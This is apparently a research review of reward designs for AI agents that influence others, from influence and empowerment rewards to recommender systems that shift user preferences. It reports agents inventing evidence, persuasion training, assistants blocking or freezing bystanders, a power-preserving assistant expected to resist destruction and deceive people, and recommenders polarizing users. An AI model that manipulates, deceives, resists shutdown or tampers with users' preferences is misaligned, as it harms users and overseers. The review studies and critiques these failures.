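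A good team score also doesn't mean that every member benefits. Suppose five agents in Harvest collect 20 apples each, for a total of 100. Then one agent starts keeping another away from the trees, which gives the apples time to grow back. The excluded agent now gets 4 apples and the other four get 29 each, for a total of 120. Both PMIC and MAGIC would tend to reward this, although one agent has lost most of its food. Adding up d over all influencees would have the same flaw, since large gains for some can outweigh a loss for another. The experiments with PMIC and MAGIC couldn't reveal this problem, because all agents on a team received the same reward.

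### Letting the influencee decide what to respond to

InfoPG, the method in *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming* (Konan, Seraj and Gombolay, 2022), uses each agent's own reward instead of the team's. Agents propose actions, see their neighbours' proposals and revise their own before acting. In one version, training can only strengthen an agent's responses to its neighbours. In the other, training strengthens a response if the result was better than the agent usually gets in that situation and weakens it if the result was worse.

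Here the influenced agent does the filtering, so no agent needs to know another's payoff. The table shows average team rewards in four games. The last column covers the version of the influence reward in which each agent predicts the others' actions.

| Game | InfoPG, only strengthens | InfoPG, strengthens or weakens | Influence reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative Pong | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.30 |
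| Pistonball | 7.47 | 7.33 | 4.10 |
| Multiwalker | 3.56 | 11.81 | 0.66 |
| StarCraft | 4.40 | 3.73 | 2.78 |

Both versions beat the influence reward in every game, but they also let agents exchange proposals before acting, which probably explains some of the difference. Weakening bad responses helped a lot in one game and slightly reduced the score in two others. The benefit was clearer when Konan and colleagues made one piston in Pistonball move at random. The agents that could weaken their responses coped best with this piston.

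Konan and colleagues argue that their method raises mutual information between agents when it helps and lowers it when it hurts. This claim is less well supported than the method's scores, because their lower bound on mutual information guarantees nothing. The bound has the form π log π, where π is a probability, so it is never above zero, and mutual information is never below zero.

A random neighbour is also much easier to deal with than a threatening one. InfoPG can teach an agent to ignore bad advice, but it can't protect an agent from a neighbour that controls the consequences of disobeying. An influencee does better by obeying a threat than by disobeying it, so training would strengthen its obedience.

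### Returning favours and injuries

Agents can also enforce good treatment themselves. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed agents called Reciprocators that keep a running balance of how they and another agent have affected each other. At each step,

new balance = old balance + v_in − v_out

where v_in is the other agent's effect on the Reciprocator's expected return, and v_out is the Reciprocator's effect on the other agent's. Both use the formula for v given above. The Reciprocator's extra reward is

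old balance × v_out

If the other agent has done it a favour, the balance is positive and the Reciprocator earns reward by helping. If the other agent has harmed it, the balance is negative and the Reciprocator earns reward by doing harm. For example, a favour worth 1 earns 2 when the balance is 2, and an injury of 1 also earns 2 when the balance is −2. The method therefore rewards harm as well as benefit, which is intended to teach the other agent to behave better.

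This worked well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As in the earlier opponent-shaping experiments, each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

| Pairing | First player's score | Second player's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator and ordinary learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Opponent shaper and ordinary learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |
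| Opponent shaper and Reciprocator | −0.98 | −1.06 |

The ordinary learner did almost as well as the Reciprocator, whereas the opponent shaper took nearly all the gains. The shaper could barely exploit the Reciprocator. In the coin game, pairs of Reciprocators soon learned not to take each other's coins.

Cooperation was less steady when agents learned from sampled games instead of exact calculations. The Reciprocator first taught an ordinary learner to cooperate. Once the learner cooperated predictably, its measured effect on the Reciprocator fell to zero, because v, like the influence reward, compares each action with what the agent usually does. The Reciprocator then started exploiting the learner, the learner began to defect, and the cycle repeated.

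An agent can take advantage of this by behaving badly until others expect it, so that treating them normally looks like a favour. Zhou and colleagues tried to make this harder by estimating the usual return from many past games, so that a few games of bad behaviour would hardly change the estimate. But once lowered, the estimate also takes longer to recover.

Under the formula, a Reciprocator can even gain reward by harming the other agent first and helping it later. Suppose the balance is 0 and the other agent does nothing that affects it. Harming that agent by 1 earns 0 × −1 = 0 and raises the balance to 1, as if the Reciprocator now owed compensation. Helping by 1 then earns 1 × 1 = 1 and returns the balance to 0. Overall, the Reciprocator gains a reward of 1 with no net effect on the other agent.

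This works for any such cycle. If b is the old balance and b′ the new one, then b′ = b − v_out, and squaring both sides gives

b × v_out = ½ (v_out² + b² − b′²)

If the balance ends a cycle where it began, the b terms cancel and the total reward is half the sum of the squared effects. Squares are never negative, so larger swings produce more reward, whether the cycle begins with help or harm. It is uncertain whether a trained Reciprocator would learn to exploit this, since a partner that retaliates would reduce the gain.

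### Rewarding messages that move listeners towards the truth

A designer can reward an agent for sending messages that make the listener's beliefs more accurate. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reward in a version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates try to finish their tasks while an imposter kills them one by one. When a player finds a body, everyone discusses who did it and votes to eject a suspect.

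After each message, the training program asked every living crewmate whom it would vote for. Let B be the sum of the probabilities that they gave to the true imposter. A crewmate that had just spoken earned

B after the message − B before it

If three crewmates each went from 25% to 50% on the true imposter, the speaker earned 0.75. If they became surer that an innocent player was guilty, it lost reward. The influence reward could have been just as high in both cases. (When Sarkar and colleagues trained the imposter, they reversed the sign, so it earned reward for misleading the others.)

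Sarkar and colleagues also trained the crewmates to identify the imposter from what they had seen and heard. Crewmates given both kinds of training won about twice as often as those trained only to win. They still won 51% to 56% of games against imposters that kept adapting. Most of the improvement came from learning to listen, and the reward for speaking added relatively little.

The crewmates sometimes made up evidence and said whatever was most likely to get the imposter ejected. The reward allowed this because it measured only whether listeners reached the right conclusion, not whether the evidence was real. The value-based reward d doesn't penalize lying either, so a gatekeeper that lied about a flood to keep a traveller away from bandits would earn a positive reward.

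A speaker trained this way may keep inventing evidence even when its suspicions are wrong. Suppose a crewmate's suspicions are right 60% of the time, and its made-up evidence raises a listener's belief in the true imposter by 0.4 when the suspicion is right and lowers it by 0.2 when the suspicion is wrong. Lying earns an average of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16 per listener, while saying nothing earns 0. The speaker therefore does better by lying, although 40% of the time it helps condemn an innocent crewmate. Listeners could learn to discount such claims, but Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates who hadn't witnessed the murder tended to support other players' accusations, including the imposter's. They consider the lying potentially dangerous outside a game.

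More recently, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used almost the same calculation in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, but without comparing the listener's beliefs to the truth. They trained a language model to persuade another model playing a reluctant patient, client, employee or friend. After each reply, they measured how strongly the listener would answer yes to three questions, such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. They rewarded the persuader for any increase and added a final reward that was highest if the listener fully accepted. The persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the belief measurements.

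Liu and colleagues reward the change in belief so that a persuader gets no credit for a listener who was receptive from the start. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the listener would be right to accept. One of the three questions is whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, but a persuader could also get a favorable answer by only seeming to understand.

Both studies had direct access to what the listeners believed. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found that many changes in agents' beliefs did not show in their messages, which suggests that reading the conversation alone would not have been enough. With human listeners, a designer would have to rely on what people said they believed.

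### What each method needs to know

Jaques and colleagues designed the influence reward to avoid the need to see other agents' rewards. Most of the fixes bring back that need or replace it with another requirement.

| Method | Information needed in training |
| --- | --- |
| Influence reward | How others respond to the agent's actions |
| Value-based reward (Wang and colleagues) | Other agents' positions, actions, rewards and value functions |
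| PMIC and MAGIC | The team's shared score and the full state of the game |
| InfoPG | The agent's own reward and its neighbours' proposed actions |
| Reciprocators | Every agent's rewards and the full state of the game |
| Truth-directed messages | The correct answer and the listeners' beliefs |

In a simulation, this information is easy to get because the training program already has it. Wang et al. and Yu et al. use it only during training, after which their agents act on their own observations. It is much harder to get when the agents belong to different owners or when the influencee is a person. An influencee that reports its own payoffs also has a reason to exaggerate. If it multiplies every reported gain and loss by ten, d becomes ten times as large, and its interests count for ten times as much.

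An influencer could instead use a model of its own reward to estimate the influencee's payoffs, as in the method of Mohamed and colleagues. That protects privacy, but it assumes that all agents want the same things. An influencer that loves apples would estimate that apples benefit an influencee that is allergic to them.

Even an accurate record of the influencee's reward can leave out things the influencee cares about. Suppose the record counts 1 for each apple but omits the effort of fetching it, which lowers the influencee's welfare by 1.5. An influencer that gets the influencee to fetch an apple earns +1 for leaving it 0.5 worse off. The more heavily the designer weights the recorded reward, the more strongly the influencer will push the influencee to fetch apples. The record becomes even harder to interpret if the influencer can change what the influencee wants. Rewarding the influencer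 for giving others more options would avoid the need for such a record.

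## Rewarding an agent for widening another's options

A designer can reward an assistant for increasing another agent's empowerment, meaning that agent's control over its own future, without knowing what the agent wants. At the wall with two gates, such an assistant would leave both open.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed empowerment as a general guide for robots, with aims similar to those of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. A robot following it would not need to understand rules in human language. It would protect its human partner because injury or death would reduce or eliminate what that person can do.

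### Trapped figures and a lunar lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested the idea in simulation and then with real users. They gave an assistant the reward

R = R₀ + c × (the human's empowerment)

where R₀ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight.

In the simulation, blocks hemmed in a figure at the centre of a grid, and only the assistant could move them. Rival assistants tried to infer the figure's goal from its movements. Each row of the table covers 100 trials.

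| Assistant | Figure reached its goal | Average steps when it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses between two possible goals, including the real one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Chooses between two possible goals, neither of them real | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes the figure's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-inferring assistants failed when they put a block on the real goal, because the figure then waited beside the block and gave them no further clues. Empowerment avoided this mistake but took longer, so it worked better only when the assistant had a poor idea of what the figure might want.

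Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that couldn't see the flags could override the player's controls. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot was trained with the empowerment bonus and 17% of the time when it was trained without it. The copilot trained with the bonus mostly kept the craft steady.

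True empowerment took too long to calculate during play, so Du and colleagues instead measured how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random simulations. Since player and copilot shared one craft, this measured how controllable the craft was, not how much of that control the player had. Players rated their own control higher with the bonus, but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of survey questions.

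### Estimating options from behaviour

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques rewarded a helper for the number of states another agent, the leader, could reach within a few steps. In larger games they used a simpler measure, the entropy of the leader's next action. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, this helper was about as useful to the leader as one rewarded for the apples the leader collected. In a game of tag, helpers trained this way learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and did so better than helpers given the leader's own reward, possibly because that reward changed only when something went wrong.

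In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) used a measure they call effective empowerment. It is the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and the states that follow, without maximizing over all possible behaviour. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with a random one and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward.

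They also proved a link between effective empowerment, E, and the person's reward:

√E ≤ (β ÷ e) J

Here J is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, β is how reliably they choose good actions, and e is the constant approximately equal to 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over every state, that the person can reach all of them, and that the calculation extends far enough into the future. Because J is an average, an assistant could raise E while making the person's actual goal harder to reach.

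The entropy of a person's actions and effective empowerment over a single step are both zero if the person always does the same thing, as is the influence reward. If a traveller always takes the left road, worth 1, and never the right, worth 0.6, both measures are 0 bits, although both roads are open. If an assistant charged a toll of 0.4 on the left road, the two roads would be worth the same, and the traveller might choose at random. Both measures would then rise to 1 bit, while the traveller's payoff would fall to 0.6. Empowerment in the original sense, which measures what the traveller could do, would be 1 bit with or without the toll.

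### Coding assistants that stop at a decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the connection with predictability to coding assistants. Predictable code carries little information about where a program is going, so a programmer gives up little control by letting an assistant write it. A good assistant would finish the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

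To train one, they cut programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that came next. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. If each word has a 90% chance of being next, two words together have an 81% chance and three have 73%, so a threshold of 80% ends the suggestion after two. The method needs no human feedback. (Even the programs in the training data were a language model's attempts at competition problems.)

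In a test on 554 new problems, a second language model played the programmer. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with these assistants than with conventionally fine-tuned ones. Eighteen people then compared one of the assistants, which had a threshold of only about 6%, with an untrained model limited to short suggestions.

| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, short suggestions |
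| --- | --- | --- |
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

By these figures, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. People preferred the trained assistant even though they used its help less often, which fits the idea that they disliked having to check and reject suggestions. The comparison can't show how much of this preference came from the assistant stopping at the right places and how much from it interrupting less.

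Predictability is also only a rough guide to which decisions matter. A variable's name is hard to predict and recurs throughout a program, so it shares a lot of information with the later text, but it doesn't affect what the program does. A student may also need to write the predictable parts for practice. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support their users' agency, gives high scores to models that guide a student without giving away the answer.

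### What happens to bystanders

In the experiments so far, the assistant had one agent to help and no one else to consider. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander, an agent that the assistant affects but is not trying to help.

They measure the bystander's effective empowerment at each step of an episode and add up the results, with later steps counting for less. Call the total J_B. The bystander disempowerment caused by an assistant is then

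D = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. The reference in their experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

Their theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference does, and the resulting losses exceed anything the bystander gains in other ways, the bystander ends up disempowered. For instance, if the trained assistant takes four more of these actions than the reference, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, the bystander loses at least 2 bits and is worse off unless gains elsewhere make up for the loss. The theorem is more an accounting of losses and gains than a prediction, since someone has to run the assistant to find out how often it takes such actions.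 A layout with opportunities for harm disempowers the bystander only if the assistant uses them.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. Each layout had walls, movable boxes, a bystander and a user that started out hemmed in. Both the user and the bystander took the shortest path to a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. For each layout, one assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment, and another learned to help the user reach its inferred goal. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander.

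| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without being on the grid itself | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. Greater ability therefore didn't always mean more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an empowerment-maximizing assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way.

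They explain the gap in the last row by how each assistant treats the bystander's movements. The goal-inferring assistant treats them as noise that interferes with getting the user to its goal, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. The other assistant estimates the user's empowerment by simulating a few steps in which everyone else moves at random. Its estimate already allows for a wandering bystander, so it has less reason to freeze the bystander. One could test this hypothesis by simulating a bystander that heads for its own goal. If the explanation is right, the low rate of 27% depends partly on the assistant's unrealistic picture of the bystander.

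The choice of reference may also affect that row. A random assistant with the power to freeze will presumably use it occasionally, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet. This makes the 96% figure more striking and the 27% figure less reassuring.

Rates near 50% are hard to interpret for another reason. The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant equally likely to help or hinder the bystander would disempower it in about half of the layouts. The figures for the first two sets of abilities are therefore weak evidence that the assistant systematically tends to harm the bystander, though they show that harm is common.

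Yang and colleagues also watched assistants in some of the layouts with the greatest disempowerment. One that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. It did this when maximizing empowerment but not when inferring the user's goal. An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, though not in every run.

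In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that held it there. This is disempowerment compared with a random assistant, which might move the box by chance, but only a failure to help compared with having no assistant. In the fourth layout, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. None of these assistants received a reward for harming the bystander or having power over it.

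### Dividing power between people

An obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 separate layouts where agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. When the assistant instead maximized the sum of both agents' empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also collected significantly more reward, but the user collected significantly less.

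The sum gave the two agents equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer to whom to put first. Equal weights also don't protect any individual. If two people have 1 bit each, an assistant that maximizes the sum would take away one person's only choice whenever doing so gave the other more than 1 extra bit.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective to prevent this. They begin by measuring one person's power as

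W = log₂ Σ p(g)², summed over the goals g the person might have

where p(g) is the probability that the person would attain g if they wanted it. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, attains any given one half the time and has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The assistant needs a model of how people act when they have a particular goal, including the mistakes they make, but it doesn't need to know which goal anyone has.

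To combine people, the assistant tries to keep this total low:

Σ 2^(−ξW), summed over everyone

The number ξ sets how much extra weight the total gives to the people with the least power. With ξ at 1, two people with 1 bit each contribute ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the total stays above 1 however much power the other gains. Because the assistant tries to keep the total low, it won't take away one person's last choice for the other's benefit.

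This protection weakens as the group grows. Three people with 1 bit each give a total of 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3, the total is 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, and the assistant prefers the lower total. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proves that gains by k other people, who also start with 1 bit each, can't outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against a million others, ξ has to be about 20. At that value, a small gain for one person counts about a million times as much as the same gain for someone with 1 more bit of power.

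The 2026 paper derives the form of the total from axioms, for example that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. The axioms require ξ to be positive but don't determine how large it should be, so the designer still has to choose how to weight people relative to each other. The designer must also decide who counts as a person, which Heitzig and Potham expect to be a problem when the objective covers very large populations.

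In their one learning experiment, a simulated robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way so that a person could get through. It learned to do this in all five training runs without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment involved only one person, so it didn't test how the robot would divide power among several people.

### Options a person would rather give up

Achieving a goal often means giving up other options. Landing a spacecraft ends the flight, and Du and colleagues found that a copilot with too large an empowerment bonus overrode the player and hovered. Franzmeyer and colleagues put the leader's apple in a dead end, where there is little room to move, and helpers that looked only a few steps ahead sometimes blocked the leader from entering. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who can travel to fewer places on holiday if they have a child.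 An assistant should not try to stop them from having one.

Looking further ahead solved the problem in the dead end because the leader could come back out, so it doesn't help when the choice is permanent. The copilot's designers knew that players wanted to land, so they could reduce the bonus until players were able to. An assistant that knows nothing about a person's goals can't tell whether it is preserving options the person values or getting in the way.

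More options can also make it harder to choose well. Heitzig and Potham's measure takes account of this because p(g) falls as the menu grows. They model a person who picks the right item from a menu of k with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1), where β again measures how reliably the person chooses. With β at 3, the results are:

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the one wanted | Power (W) | Ordinary empowerment |
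| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

Power is highest at about 19 items, while ordinary empowerment keeps rising as the menu grows. A person choosing from 19 items gets the wrong one nearly half the time. If what they want is also on the menu of five, they would do better with that menu. The 19-item menu scores higher because the measure also counts the 14 other things they might have wanted.

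A person may want help restricting her own choices. For example, a smoker who is trying to quit might ask an assistant to lock up her cigarettes for the night. Without the lock, she can always smoke if she wants to, but she succeeds in abstaining only half the time she wants to. Offering the lock doesn't increase her ordinary empowerment, since she could already end the night either way. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, she has log₂(1 + ¼) = 0.32 bits without the lock. If she can choose whether to use it, she can be sure of either outcome and has 1 bit, so the assistant has a reason to offer it.

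The difficulty comes later in the evening, when she asks for the key. If the cigarettes stay locked up, only one outcome is possible and she has 0 bits. Unlocking them would bring her back to 0.32 bits, so the assistant has a reason to break its promise. Heitzig and Potham show that their assistant would choose to make binding commitments where it can, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. That would help the smoker, but only if the assistant can bind itself. Giving up options can also help a person bargain. In Schelling's account, a negotiator who can't make a concession may get better terms than one who can.

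An assistant that values people's power may also resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham expect theirs to allow a pause button in most cases but disable a button that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help. A person might want to destroy the assistant anyway, and it would stop them in order to preserve their power. To make people less dependent on the assistant, Heitzig and Potham suggest having it plan as if it might at any time start acting randomly or even trying to reduce people's power.

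They also expect that the assistant might manipulate people. If everyone would do better by cooperating, but each person would defect if they knew what the others were likely to do, the assistant could increase their total power by giving them false beliefs about one another. They suggest penalizing any difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the assistant itself predicts. But they are not sure that such side effects are undesirable, since the assistant would cause them only when doing so increased people's total power. This argument holds only if the measure of power captures everything that matters to people, including not being deceived.

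## Recommender systems that change what their users prefer

The rewards for helping another agent all treat that agent's wants as fixed. But people's wants change, and a system that serves someone every day can help change them. The most familiar example is a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees. Companies mostly train these systems to increase engagement, which covers clicks, likes, replies and time spent. A system can increase engagement by learning what a user likes. It can also cause a preference shift (a change in what the user wants) towards something easier to supply.

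Neither engagement nor the influence reward measures the other party's welfare. The influence reward rewards influence itself, so an influencer that always does the same thing gets no reward. For a recommender, influence is only a means to more clicks. Once a user reliably clicks on one kind of video, the recommender can show that kind every day without losing reward. It therefore gains from making its users predictable and has no reason to be unpredictable itself. Engagement is also a better guide to welfare than influence is, since people tend to click on things they like and can close the app if it annoys them.

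### Why planning ahead strengthens the incentive

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and an item as another list, x. The engagement from that item is

r = u · x

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A recommender can raise r at once by choosing a better x. If what it shows today alters u, it can also raise r tomorrow.

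Suppose a user clicks on gardening videos 50% of the time and on angry political videos 30% of the time. Seeing one political video raises her chance of clicking on the next political video to 80%, and her interest in gardening stays the same. The recommender will show her two videos.

| Plan | Clicks from first video | Clicks from second video | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gardening twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
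| Politics twice | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A recommender trained only on the next click starts with gardening. One trained on the total starts with politics. If the second click counts for γ times as much as the first, politics wins when

0.3 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which means whenever γ is above ⅔.

Shifting the user's interest to politics loses the recommender 0.2 clicks on the first video but gains it clicks on every later one. Over 30 videos, gardening gets 15 clicks and politics gets 23.5. With that many videos, politics would get more clicks even if the first political video raised her interest in politics only to 51%.

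Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this strategy user tampering. They trace it through a causal diagram in which a recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect her later behaviour, which affects the reward. The recommender can learn that certain early recommendations tend to lead to more clicks later without representing her opinions.

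They also distinguish a recommender that could learn to tamper from one that has learned to. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, under the same training, if recommendations had no effect on preferences. In the gardening example, a recommender trained without that effect would never start with politics.

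*RecoMind* (2025) describes growing interest in using reinforcement learning for recommendation, which can account for long-term effects, but also calls the move away from ordinary prediction costly and risky for companies. Pinterest has deployed rewards for long-term engagement and retention on several parts of its site, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). One of these rewards credits a recommendation when people start using the site for things beyond their established interests. This explicitly rewards a change in what users do, though the change may well be good for them.

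### A simulated recommender that polarized its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender to recommend 30 posts in a row to one of five simulated users. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earned reward for clicks. The most left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in this effect because some studies of social media had found that exposure to opposing views can polarize people.

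With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. After that it showed them mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user could not be polarized in this simulation, and the recommender showed that user posts that matched their initial tastes.

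By a rough calculation, the detour earns more clicks. Showing the most left-wing user only left-wing posts would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If seven right-wing posts were enough to bring the user to the limit, the recommender would get 0.7 clicks from those and 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 from the rest, or about 18 in total.

However, a much cruder rule, which recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate so far, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the polarizing policy even though a safer one earned a similar reward. But ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the crude rule must have accidentally polarized its users somewhat too, which weakens the comparison. The result shows that a standard algorithm can find the polarizing strategy when the simulation contains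 it, but it is little evidence of how much a real platform would gain.

### Short-sighted training is not a complete safeguard

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a recommender can learn to change its users even when it is rewarded only for the next click. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it with enough training. Rewarding only the next click is meant to hide the incentive to change users, but other parts of the training process can reveal it.

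The simplest test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. The agent's discount factor was zero, so it should have ignored the next reward and defected, as agents with ordinary training did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The agents often cooperated, especially in large populations. Each learner was trained only to maximize its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate earned more over time and so were more likely to be copied. Even without population-based training, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move tended to match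 its previous one, so cooperation coincided with good rewards and the algorithm overestimated its value.

They found a similar effect in a toy news site. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which kind of article each user would click on. Showing an article always increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often when the top article interested them more. The recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by changing users' interests or by driving away users who were hard to predict.

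Across 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. Some drift was inevitable under either method because the simulation made interest grow with exposure, so the evidence is the difference between the two. At accuracies above 60%, population-based training produced more drift than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Below that level it produced less, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could use the opportunity to influence their users.

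Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that any later benefit from influencing one group of users would go to the next learner. This largely worked in the simple tests, but not on the news site.

### Penalizing the shift

Carroll and colleagues instead kept the long horizon and changed the reward. Their reward adds two terms to the engagement a recommender actually gets. The first is the engagement the same items would have earned if the user still had her initial preferences. The second is the engagement they would have earned if she had the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. Carroll and colleagues treat random recommendations as an approximation to having no recommender.

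The first of these extra terms is enough to reverse the result in the gardening example. Two political videos earn 1.1 clicks from the user whose preferences shift, and would have earned 0.6 if her preferences had stayed the same, for a total of 1.7. Two gardening videos earn 1.0 in both cases, for a total of 2.0.

The simulation represents preferences as directions on a circle. Users' preferences start near 130° and drift towards ones that suit the content they expect to see. Users with preferences near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The table shows how the items chosen by each of four recommenders scored under three sets of preferences.

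| Recommender | Actual engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences after random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, new reward | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, new reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by driving most users' preferences towards the same point on the circle. Under their original preferences, those users would have valued its items at slightly below zero. The short-horizon recommender pushed preferences in the same direction, though less strongly, so a system can shift preferences without planning to.

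The new reward largely prevented this, but some of the success was guaranteed, because the last two columns measure what the recommender was rewarded for. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30% compared with the unmodified long-horizon recommender, which a company might not accept. Whether users are better off under the new reward depends on which of their preferences should count.

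Nobody can observe users' preferences directly on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model to infer preferences from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to forecast how those preferences would change under a new recommender. The forecasts ranked the recommenders correctly but made the worst one look safer than it was. Judged by users' initial preferences, its items were forecast to score 1.28, but the true figure was −0.08. The method also needs a correct account of how people choose given their preferences, although it still worked when that account was somewhat wrong.

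### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Experiments on real platforms have found much smaller effects than the simulations, and sometimes none. During the 2020 US election, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with posts in order of time. As reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), users then spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Nor did attitudes change in related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

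These large, careful experiments are strong evidence against the view that ranking algorithms quickly change people's politics. But participants had already been using the algorithm, possibly for years, before it was switched off for them. If it had changed them, a few months without it might not reverse the effect.

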